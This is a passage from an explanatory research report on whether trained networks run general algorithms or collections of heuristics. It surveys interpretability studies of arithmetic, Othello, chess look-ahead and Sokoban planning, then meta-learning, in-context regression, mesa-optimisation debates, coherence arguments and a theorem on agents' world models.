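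Both accounts could be partly right. A neuron that fires when a number is even might be reading the dial of 2, and one that fires for a range of answers might be reading a slower dial together with the part that increases steadily. Each of Nikankin and colleagues' rules would then describe what one neuron reads, and the neurons together would carry out the rotation. All the rules would rely on one regular format for numbers, but no single component would do the adding. Ablation can't easily rule this out, because removing the neurons that carry out a rotation would also do the most damage to the sums for which they are most active.

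The two accounts also differ in scope. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic arithmetic operations and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. They accept that dial-like features exist but think they are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence is strongest for addition. Their helix preserved less of the information GPT-J uses to multiply by 1.5 or divide by 5 than the general-purpose summary did. They also say the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

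Neither mechanism is much like column addition. These models read a number such as 226 as a single unit rather than digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which read one digit at a time might work differently. Numbers up to 1,000 form only about a million pairs, so a few thousand overlapping rules can cover them fairly well. A problem with many more cases would be a harder test.

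### Othello and the planets

Researchers trained a transformer with 25 million weights on sequences of random legal moves in Othello, a game with a very large number of possible positions. The network learned to predict which moves were legal next, although its training data did not include the state of the board. By 2023, probes could recover the contents of each square from its activations almost perfectly. When researchers edited the activations to change a square, the network's predictions changed to match the new position. It seemed to have acquired a world model just by learning to predict moves.

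In 2024 another group examined how the network works out what is on the board. One neuron followed the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. This rule applied only to these squares, whereas a programmer would write one procedure for flipping any line of pieces. The rule was sometimes wrong, and later layers corrected it. Othello has 1,036 patterns of pieces that make some move legal, and for about three-quarters of them the group found neurons in three of the later layers that detected them almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the relevant move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, so each rule seemed to contribute a little. The group's best guess was that the network used many heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also used a compact algorithm.

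Many local rules can therefore produce an accurate world model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such a model helps a network learn something new. They trained several types of network on Othello, then gave each one many small sets of extra examples with made-up labels that depended only on the board position. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. The transformer did this no better than one that had never trained on Othello, and was worse at telling different positions apart. It tended to treat two positions alike if they had the same legal moves, which was all its original training required.

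In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun, each in a different solar system, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in systems it had never seen. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, because he had discovered that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation, F = G m₁m₂ / r², in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. His laws also solve many problems unrelated to predicting orbits.

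To find out whether the network had taken the same step, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a model that started with the true masses, positions and velocities.

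Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned piecemeal heuristics. It clearly did not apply one law of gravity across solar systems. But the test measured how the network learns a new task and did not examine its mechanism. A network could lack Newton's law and still have a single general method for continuing an ellipse. The test was also hard. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the planets' positions revealed almost nothing about their masses because the simulation left out their pull on one another. This doesn't explain why distance was missing from most of the formulas, since the positions show it directly.

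*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the reason for the failure unclear and looks for it in the network's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it tends to learn. An earlier experiment, cited by Vafa and colleagues, gives this explanation some support. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a different type of network and found that it could recover the law of gravitation from orbital data. The ordinary transformer did not have these laws built in, and it could score almost perfectly without learning the law of gravitation.

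### Looking ahead in chess

The best-known evidence for the other side comes from a chess network. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, without the tree search. This network is the counterpart of the AlphaGo network that *Agents and Devices* classed as entirely reactive. It has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and even without search it is rated over 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

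The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker version could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it chooses the knight move because of the checkmate that follows, the activations for h4 should affect that choice even though nothing has moved there yet.

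Jenner and colleagues used patching to disrupt the network's activations at the square of White's second move in each puzzle. In layer 10, the average effect was equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Disrupting the most important of the other squares, excluding two that were bound to matter, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

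The researchers also found part of the mechanism. One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, stops this flow. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, doing so reduced the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continued beyond White's second move, stopping the relevant heads from passing on the consequences of that move reduced the odds by at least the same amount in 60% of cases.

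Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also tested only the correct line of play, which is not enough to show that the network searches.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces in the same network of the line of play as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the evidence was much weaker for moves that far ahead. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network rated two first moves about equally. Disrupting the network's processing of the square used by the follow-up to one of these moves often made the network more likely to choose the other. This would be expected if the network were comparing the two lines, and it is the closest thing to evidence of search in this network.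 Still, Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

The details support both interpretations. The head in layer 12 appears to do the same job later in a sequence as it does at the start, which looks like a reusable procedure. But it matters most in certain patterns, such as when the opponent captures on the square where the first piece has just landed. It also matters more when checkmate is near, while a different head is more active when it isn't. The look-ahead seems to consist of several parts, each specialised for certain situations.

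### When heuristics overrule look-ahead

The network sometimes finds the right move by looking ahead but doesn't play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a method called the logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. In many puzzles, the logit lens showed the winning move at a middle layer, but the final output was a different move. Among puzzles that met Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty, the network solved 23,601 and had "forgotten" the winning move in another 8,648.

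The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Disrupting the square of the player's second move affected its output, and a probe could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues also found that early and middle layers favoured attack, while later layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king.

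They suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference matters, but the shift did more than uncover answers the network had already found. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before, and failed 129 that it used to get right. The shift probably made the network's play more aggressive in general.

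Leela's network learns to imitate the moves that its tree search chooses. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93% of its weight on the correct move on average, so the training target did not cause the failures. The network seems to have learned a heuristic of playing safe, which is right in most games but wrong in these rare positions.

Ruthenis argued that a general algorithm controls when heuristics are used. This network does something closer to the reverse, since a heuristic in the last layers determines whether the network uses the result of look-ahead. So even if researchers find a real planning mechanism in a network and show that it affects the output, the network may still act on something else. Sandmann and colleagues did most of their causal tests on a single network, though they found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela.

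### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Sokoban is therefore a common test of planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied DRC, a Sokoban agent that Guez and colleagues had introduced earlier. "Model-free" means that the designers gave the agent neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure, and it learned from reward alone. Its network is recurrent, so it can run the same layers repeatedly and carry results from one pass to the next.

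The researchers first used probes to look for concepts that would be useful for planning. They then followed how the agent combined these concepts into plans. Finally, they altered the plans and found that the agent's behaviour changed, so the plans helped determine what it did. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation, as one would expect if it used that computation to plan.

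The agent's method closely resembles a parallel bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a route. In Sokoban, this means something like the following:

1. Extend a possible route forwards from a box, one push at a time.
2. Extend another route backwards from a target, through the squares from which a box could reach it.
3. Join the two where they meet.
4. In the parallel version, do this for several boxes and targets at the same time.

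Searching from both ends takes about half as many sequential steps as searching from one end, because each part covers only half the distance. On an open grid it also examines roughly half as many cells. Both savings would help a network that must act after a limited number of passes. Bush and colleagues base the comparison with bidirectional search on a qualitative analysis, so it is less certain than their finding that the plans affect behaviour. Sandmann and colleagues also cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues as evidence of planning in Sokoban.

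### Where planning appears

Researchers have found planning in networks whose training tasks rewarded it. Leela's network had to imitate a tree search, and the Sokoban agent had to avoid pushes that would make the puzzle unsolvable later. In contrast, the Othello network learned from random games and only had to identify legal moves, not good ones. The orbit network only had to predict the next position, which it could do without modelling forces. Planning would not have helped with either of these last two tasks, so their results don't show that networks in general tend to learn heuristics.

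The regularity of the task also matters, though less obviously. Addition is more regular than chess, yet language models still seem to add with many overlapping rules, perhaps because the number of cases is manageable and the models don't receive digits separately. Chess and Sokoban also have simple rules that apply everywhere on the board, but they have far too many positions for a network to learn a response to each. A small change in the position can completely alter the best move, so rules based on how a position looks are less reliable. Sokoban resembles a maze, where even Vendrov expected search to have an advantage. However, Turner reported several context-dependent influences in his maze-solving network, so a regular spatial task doesn't guarantee that a single objective will control the network's behaviour.

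The number of computation steps available to a network also matters, as Vendrov stressed. The recurrent Sokoban agent can repeat its computation and does better when it has more time. A person following a game of Othello updates the board after every move, but a transformer can't do this within its layers, because by the time it has worked out one position, too few layers remain to use the result for the next. One reader of the Othello work suggested that a bag of heuristics might be close to the best that such a network can do.

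Vafa and colleagues found some support for this in a much simpler task, tracking a point as it moves left and right along a short line. They gave each network a score from 0 to 1 for treating sequences that ended in the same place alike. With five possible positions, the transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78. But the transformer had no such disadvantage on Othello, and Leela's network looks ahead with only 15 layers and no repetition. A fixed number of layers seems to limit how far a network can plan without preventing planning altogether. Cruz thought the seventh move was close to Leela's limit.

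The breadth of training is the hardest of these factors to judge. None of these studies changed it while keeping everything else the same, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The language models had by far the broadest training and provided some of the best evidence for heuristics, while the two networks that plan each learned only one game. If broad training produces general planners, it doesn't seem to do so for every task a model learns. But sums are a very small part of what language models learn, and these experiments covered only answers given immediately, without written working.

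The planning researchers have found is general only within a game. Leela's network can look ahead in new chess positions, and the Sokoban agent can plan for new arrangements of boxes. But many of the chess network's attention heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and would not help it plan a journey. The experiments also don't show that either network could plan for a different goal, such as losing as quickly as possible or arranging the boxes in a line. Wentworth's general-purpose search would have to accept goals like these. Cruz suggests testing the chess network on games with slightly different rules, which would be a first step towards finding out how far its planning extends.

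## When training on many tasks produces a learning algorithm

The planning mechanisms in the chess and Sokoban networks each work for one game. A network could be general in a different way if it contained a procedure for learning unfamiliar tasks as it encountered them. The network claim would then be almost literally true, because the trained network would contain a learning algorithm separate from the one that trained it. Researchers have found that training on many related tasks can produce such a network, at least when the tasks are simple.

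### Learning with frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a network on a long series of two-armed bandit problems. In each problem, the network repeatedly chose between left and right. Each side gave a reward with some probability, which the network had to discover and which changed with the next problem. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It tried both sides and gradually settled on the better one, taking longer when the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 than when they were 0.75 and 0.25.

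The weights no longer changed, so the network must have been learning through its activations. It was a recurrent network, so they could carry a record of earlier choices and rewards. Wang and colleagues name three conditions that together are enough to produce this effect:

1. The network is recurrent, and its inputs include information about its own actions and the rewards they earned.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights.
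3. The environment poses a series of related tasks instead of a single task.

They call the effect *meta-reinforcement learning* and propose that the brain meets all three conditions. In this theory, the chemical messenger dopamine slowly adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex, and this turns the prefrontal cortex into a second, much faster learning system.

An earlier paper, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), compared such a network with human-designed methods for bandit problems. After training on 20,000 problems of 100 choices each, the network lost less reward through bad choices than two standard methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than Gittins indices, the theoretical optimum for these problems. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical run probably did worse. When the researchers removed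 reward information from the input, performance fell to chance. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), published at about the same time, reported that a network trained in a similar way performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms on new problems.

The learned algorithm can be quite unlike the one that trained it. In the 2018 paper, the training algorithm had a learning rate of 0.00005, so each experience changed the weights only slightly. The frozen network revised its choices at a rate orders of magnitude higher. Like people, it revised them faster in periods when the payoffs kept changing. Another network, trained on problems in which the two probabilities always added up to 1, found the better side sooner than one trained on unrelated probabilities, because a disappointing result on the left was evidence in favour of the right.

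### Does this count as mesa-optimisation?

Some writers on AI alignment took these results as evidence that mesa-optimisers can arise spontaneously. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the results should not have surprised anyone. He argued that a good policy for a bandit problem has to depend on what has happened so far, just as a policy for the video game Pong has to depend on where the ball is. An ordinary policy that responds to its observations can sound like a remarkable discovery because AI researchers call the standard methods for bandits "learning algorithms". He considered the results almost no evidence that a network's weights would come to encode a search. But he expected any intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning to learn without changes to its weights, since he could hardly imagine calling it intelligent otherwise.

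According to *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019), this kind of network can be described both as a freestanding learning algorithm and as a policy for one large task in which the network cannot directly observe which problem it faces.

The learned algorithm may be very simple, as an experiment that Wang and colleagues recreated shows. In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always earned food, and let them choose six times before he replaced both objects. The monkeys eventually learned to choose at random the first time and base their later choices on the result. The network learned to do much the same with images it had never seen. This only requires sticking with the first choice if it was rewarded and otherwise switching to the other object. The rule works for any pair of objects, so it is a general method within this task,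 but it is also a very simple heuristic.

Evan Hubinger, who was lead author on the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisation, largely agreed with Shah. He pointed out that the training algorithm can change the weights only after the network has acted and received its reward. If acting well requires learning something first, the network has to do that learning itself. Another participant objected that a training algorithm could update the weights after every step, and that even then the network would probably still develop its own learning algorithm. They suspected that weight updates are a poor way to keep track of what happens within one problem.

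Under either explanation, some form of learning should appear inside a network whenever its tasks vary and it has to adapt quickly. Hubinger thought this applied to predicting text too, because a model has to work out from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. But neither explanation requires the network to compare plans. In Abram Demski's terms, a bandit network is clearly a controller but may not be a selector. Demski thought this kind of responsiveness comes in degrees, and he saw no reason why training would stop producing more sophisticated forms of it.

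### A formula instead of a list

A bandit network's behaviour does not show whether it has one method or many stored responses. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment designed so that the two would produce different results.

They trained transformers on linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relationship to data. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. For each example, the network sees a list of eight random numbers, x, and an output

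y = w·x + noise,

where w·x means multiplying each number in x by the matching number in w and adding the results. A prompt contains up to 16 examples that all use the same w, and the network has to predict each output from the examples before it. This is in-context learning, since the weights stay fixed while the predictions improve.

During training, every w came from a fixed list of M tasks. If a network has memorised the list, the best it can do is to estimate w as a weighted average of the tasks on it:

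ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1. A task on the list gets a high weight if it would have predicted the examples in the prompt accurately. The other method is ridge regression, which uses no list:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

X is a table whose rows are the inputs of the examples so far, y is the list of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula finds the w that best fits the examples, with a penalty for large values that keeps it from fitting the noise too closely. It is the best possible method when w is drawn from the normal distribution that the researchers used to generate the tasks.

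To see the difference, suppose each task is defined by one number, w, instead of eight. The memorised list contains only w = 1 and w = −1, and the prompt contains four examples from a new task with w = 0.4, each with x = 1 and y = 0.4. The first method puts nearly all its weight on the closer task, so it estimates w as almost exactly 1. Ridge regression gives 1.6 / 4.25, or about 0.38. With 16 such examples, ridge regression gives about 0.39, while the first method's estimate moves even closer to 1, away from the true value of 0.4.

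With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the weighted average, doing very well on tasks from the list and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks increased, its performance moved smoothly towards that of ridge regression. The researchers then trained on more data without adding tasks. With fewer than 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, more data generally made the transformer more like the weighted average, but with more than 2¹⁵ (32,768) it made the transformer more like ridge regression, on new tasks as well as old ones. The researchers call the point between these two numbers the task-diversity threshold.

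The transformer's behaviour above the threshold is odd, because the weighted average would have scored better in training. The standard run used 128 million prompts, or about 3,900 for each of 32,768 tasks, so the network had plenty of opportunity to learn the list. Perhaps it learned the list only vaguely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring each memorised task in the first formula, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the transformer still did better than this blurred list.

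The threshold also rose slowly as the problem got harder, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with dimension. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, as the compression argument would suggest, but also made the predictions less accurate. Making a small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger network can store a longer list of tasks.

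### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Raventós and colleagues compared the network's answers with those of the two formulas but did not examine how the network computed its answers. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a mechanism for similar regression tasks. The paper used a simplified transformer whose attention layers omit the usual softmax step, which turns scores into proportions.

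Suppose a program estimates w by gradient descent, starting from zero. One step with learning rate η on N examples gives

prediction for a new x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

Each earlier output yᵢ therefore contributes according to how closely its input xᵢ matches the new input. An attention layer does a very similar calculation, since it compares the current item with earlier ones and adds up information from them according to how well they match. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single simplified layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent. When they trained such a layer on regression problems, its weights matched their construction, apart from differences that don't affect the result. With ordinary layers added, their networks also solved some nonlinear problems by transforming the inputs and then fitting a linear model to them.

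They describe these networks as mesa-optimisers. One sceptic had argued that gradient descent would find it extremely hard to build an optimisation algorithm inside a network, but withdrew the argument after learning of this kind of result. The result does seem to refute the strongest form of that claim. The internal procedure also has a criterion, since it adjusts an implicit model to reduce the error on the examples in the prompt. But attention is already so close to this procedure that training has little left to build. Other kinds of optimisation, such as comparing plans, could be much harder to reach. A single step of gradient descent is also just a formula, like the direct method of solving equations that Ivan Vendrov declined to call search.

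Later work found that the result holds less exactly in other settings. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, if the data meet a certain condition, a one-layer model trained to predict the next item in a sequence learns to do one step of gradient descent. But in general it does not learn ordinary gradient descent. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) reports that a single trained layer reached the error of one gradient step and that six layers did better, but the six-layer model was hard to interpret as an optimiser or to match exactly to the original construction.

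Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object to extending the result to real language models. Their main objection is that the experiments both trained and tested networks on regression prompts. Language models train on ordinary text, which seldom consists of neat lists of inputs and outputs, yet they still learn from examples. Shen and colleagues also note that the hand-built construction would need some matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and that the matrices in LLaMa-7B are much less sparse. This point is weaker, because von Oswald and colleagues require only that certain products of matrices match their construction, and two matrices full of non-zero numbers can have a sparse product.

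The best evidence from Shen and colleagues is that the order of the examples in a prompt affects the model's answers. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. When they gave LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, its answers varied in a way that those of gradient descent did not. This is good evidence that the model does not simply run ordinary gradient descent on its prompt. It could still be running some other general learning procedure that is sensitive to order, and Shen and colleagues call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

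### When memorising wins

A general method that appears during training may not last. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear regression, classification, and guessing the mixture of coloured balls in an urn. In all three settings, the networks mostly behaved either like a predictor that had memorised the training tasks or like a general predictor that used only the distribution those tasks came from. With a moderate number of training tasks, a network usually came close to the general predictor first, then moved towards the memorising one.

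Their explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, like the one Marty and colleagues described. Here the more accurate but more complex option is the memorising predictor, whose description has to include every task on the list. According to their theory, the odds that a network prefers memorising after N training steps are given by

log odds = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC.

ΔL is the accuracy advantage of memorising on the training tasks, and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted three constants to the networks' behaviour: γ, α, and a third that controls the size of the complexity penalty. The first term grows with N, so the network eventually switches to memorising. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty would make the switch take four times as long. The theory's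 predictions of how far each network had moved from one predictor to the other correlated with the measurements at 0.98 or above.

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the task-diversity threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. But in the urn experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with a great many tasks. The threshold might therefore mark the point at which memorising takes longer than anyone trains, rather than a permanent difference in what networks learn. Raventós and colleagues had considered a similar possibility and trained a small network for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. But if the time needed to memorise grows faster than the number of tasks, as Wurgaft and colleagues found, four times as long may not have been enough. Wurgaft and colleagues' theory also allows the general method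 to persist indefinitely if there are so many tasks that the general and memorising predictors give almost the same answers.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of a network as one strategy replaced another. They trained a two-layer transformer on handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with a fixed label. Every prompt showed two characters with their labels, then a third character from the same class as one of the two. The network could copy the label from the matching example or recall it from training. The researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to find out which it was doing.

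At first the network mostly copied from the example, which would also work for labels it was not trained on. Later it relied on the labels it had learned in training, although it could use them only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the prompt. The second layer hardly changed during this switch. It kept copying a label from the prompt to the output, while the first layer changed the information that the second layer used to find that label.

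The two strategies also helped each other. When the researchers randomised the labels so that only copying could work, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memorised labels. A general strategy can therefore emerge partly because training is also building a more specialised one that uses the same parts. However, if the specialised strategy had fully formed first, the general one never appeared.

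Small details of the data affected which strategy lasted. When Singh and colleagues made the matching example in the prompt identical to the query image, instead of another drawing of the same character, copying persisted. It showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network either.

### How far the learned algorithms reach

The regression experiment is some of the clearest evidence for the one-algorithm view. The transformer would have scored better in training by memorising all of the more than 30,000 special cases, but it came to behave like a single short formula. Anyone who expects gradient descent always to accumulate special cases has to explain this result. The formula also works on tasks that never occurred in training, and such tasks were the main thing heuristics were supposed to be bad at.

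But ridge regression can learn only linear relationships. If the outputs depended on the squares of the inputs, it would fail however many examples it was given. The bandit networks have similar limits, because they learn quickly by exploiting whatever their training problems had in common. All of these networks would score low on Legg and Hutter's measure, since each can exploit only one kind of regularity.

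A supporter of the heuristics view could therefore accept all of these results and say that a language model contains many small learning procedures, each suited to a certain kind of prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues note that some researchers have described in-context learning as a single procedure, while more recent work has found different strategies under different conditions. Testing whether language models have a threshold like the one in regression would first require deciding what counts as one task in a large body of text, and Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this.

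### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its reasoning, and training makes it more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts. This might teach the model new strategies, or it might only make the model more likely to use strategies it already had but seldom used.

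Researchers can test whether training added a new strategy by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300. If the trained model solves that problem most of the time, training may only have made a rare strategy common. If the original model never succeeds in thousands of attempts, it is more plausible that training added something new.

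Reinforcement learning can create a strategy, as the bandit networks show. But those networks started with no method, whereas a language model starts with a huge number of habits learned from human writing. The experiment on handwritten characters suggests a third possibility, that training quickly builds a new strategy from parts that already served another purpose.

The distinction also blurs when a solution takes many steps. Suppose it needs ten steps, and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would complete all ten about once in 10 billion attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model completes all ten about 35% of the time. One could say that training selected ten steps the model already knew, or that it added a strategy the model had practically no chance of producing before. A more useful test would be whether the improvement extends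 to subjects left out of the training, as it should if the model has learned a general way of combining steps.

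## Whether capable models behave as coherent agents

Skill that carries over to new subjects would be one sign of a general mechanism, and consistency could be another. A model that runs one algorithm to pursue one objective should favour the same outcomes however a person words the question, whereas a collection of heuristics should apply different rules in different situations, so its apparent aims should shift. Researchers can test for consistency without access to a model's weights.

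The test can mislead in both directions. A thermostat behaves very consistently with only a switching rule, and a large set of heuristics can also behave consistently if training has rewarded them for working together. Conversely, a general algorithm can produce highly varied behaviour. The transformers that came to behave like ridge regression seemed to use a single formula, but their answers depended entirely on the examples in the prompt. A language model might similarly plan for whatever goal it finds in the prompt. It also usually chooses each word partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge. As Arghal and colleagues point out, a model that keeps failing at a task may lack the ability to do it rather than the goal of doing it.

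Consistency is therefore better evidence about whether a system has one objective than about whether it has one algorithm.

### Paying to go in circles

One theoretical reason to expect capable agents to have consistent preferences is that inconsistent ones can lead an agent to spend money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Paris to one in Oslo, Rome to Paris, and Oslo to Rome, and will pay €10 to exchange any holiday for one it prefers. It starts with a ticket to Oslo and €300. A dealer offers it Paris, then Rome, then Oslo again, and collects €10 each time. After one round the agent has a ticket to Oslo again and €30 less. After ten rounds it has no money left. An agent that ranked Rome above Paris and Paris above Oslo would have paid €20 and stopped at Rome.

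Philosophers call this a money pump, and coherence arguments generalise from it. If an agent can compare any two outcomes and its preferences never go in circles, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem extends this to uncertain outcomes. Given a few further conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, so it values an even chance of utility 10 or 0 the same as a certain utility of 5. Some writers on AI inferred that a very capable system would look like an agent with a goal, because it would have removed any inconsistency that people could exploit.

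Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't follow, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1, the maximum, at every step, whatever it does. A robot that twitches because its motors are wired to a random number generator maximises a function of this kind. The agent with the holiday tickets does too, since its utility function can assign a high value to histories in which it pays to travel in a circle.

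The objection works because U ranks whole histories. If utility depended only on where the agent ends up and how much money it has left, the circular trades would be a plain loss. Shah argued that the theorem gives no reason to assume that an AI system has preferences of this kind over outcomes. He thought people probably would build goal-directed systems, but he regarded this as a claim about how people build AI, which needs its own evidence.

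A critic replied that training supplies the evidence, because reinforcement learning in almost any environment scores a system on later outcomes and so would weed out one that ran in circles. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argued against Shah, taking "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. One reader of her essay thought that a stronger argument for utility maximisation would not help, because that description already fits every agent. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to make the description more demanding by asking whether a policy is close to the best one for many sparse reward functions, ones that give a reward in only a few situations. Shah's function is far from sparse, because it gives a reward at every step.

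The critic seems right that training pushes systems towards coherence, but it removes only the inconsistencies that reduce reward during training. The baby in Turner and Pope's example, drawn to both the juice and the friendly adult, was in a small money pump, and learning ended it without removing either shard. Coherence arguments therefore give some reason to expect a patchwork of heuristics to look more and more like a single agent, at least in familiar situations, but they don't imply that it will become one.

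### What a wide range of goals requires

A newer theorem concerns what an agent must know in order to achieve many different goals. Brooks thought that a robot could do without an internal model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this cannot be true of an agent that is general enough. They make three main assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Any state can eventually be reached from any other. The probability P that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
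2. The agent is a fixed policy that receives a goal and acts on it. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
3. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

They conclude that anyone who can observe what the agent would do when given various goals can estimate every P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

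If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.075. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9) gives an equally good estimate when n is about 900. But the agent can still know little about rare events, because if P is 0.01, with n and δ as in the first case, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than P.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. An investigator tells the agent to pull the lever 100 times and to declare at the start whether it will try to make the door open at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the more likely result. The investigator then repeats the test with other numbers in place of 30. If the agent changes its choice at around 60, the probability is about 0.6.

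This depends on the goals having several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is good only at goals it must reach with its next action, its policy may contain no information about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which breaks the third assumption. The researchers could still recover a model with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. It also proves that less general agents contain enough information to compute a model.

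An agent can have a world model in this sense without using it to plan. A table that listed the best action for every history and every goal would meet the assumptions, so an investigator could recover the probabilities from it, even though the table never predicts anything or compares plans. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They therefore use "world model" more broadly than this report does. The theorem also gives no reason to think the agent has a single goal of its own, since someone else supplies every goal.

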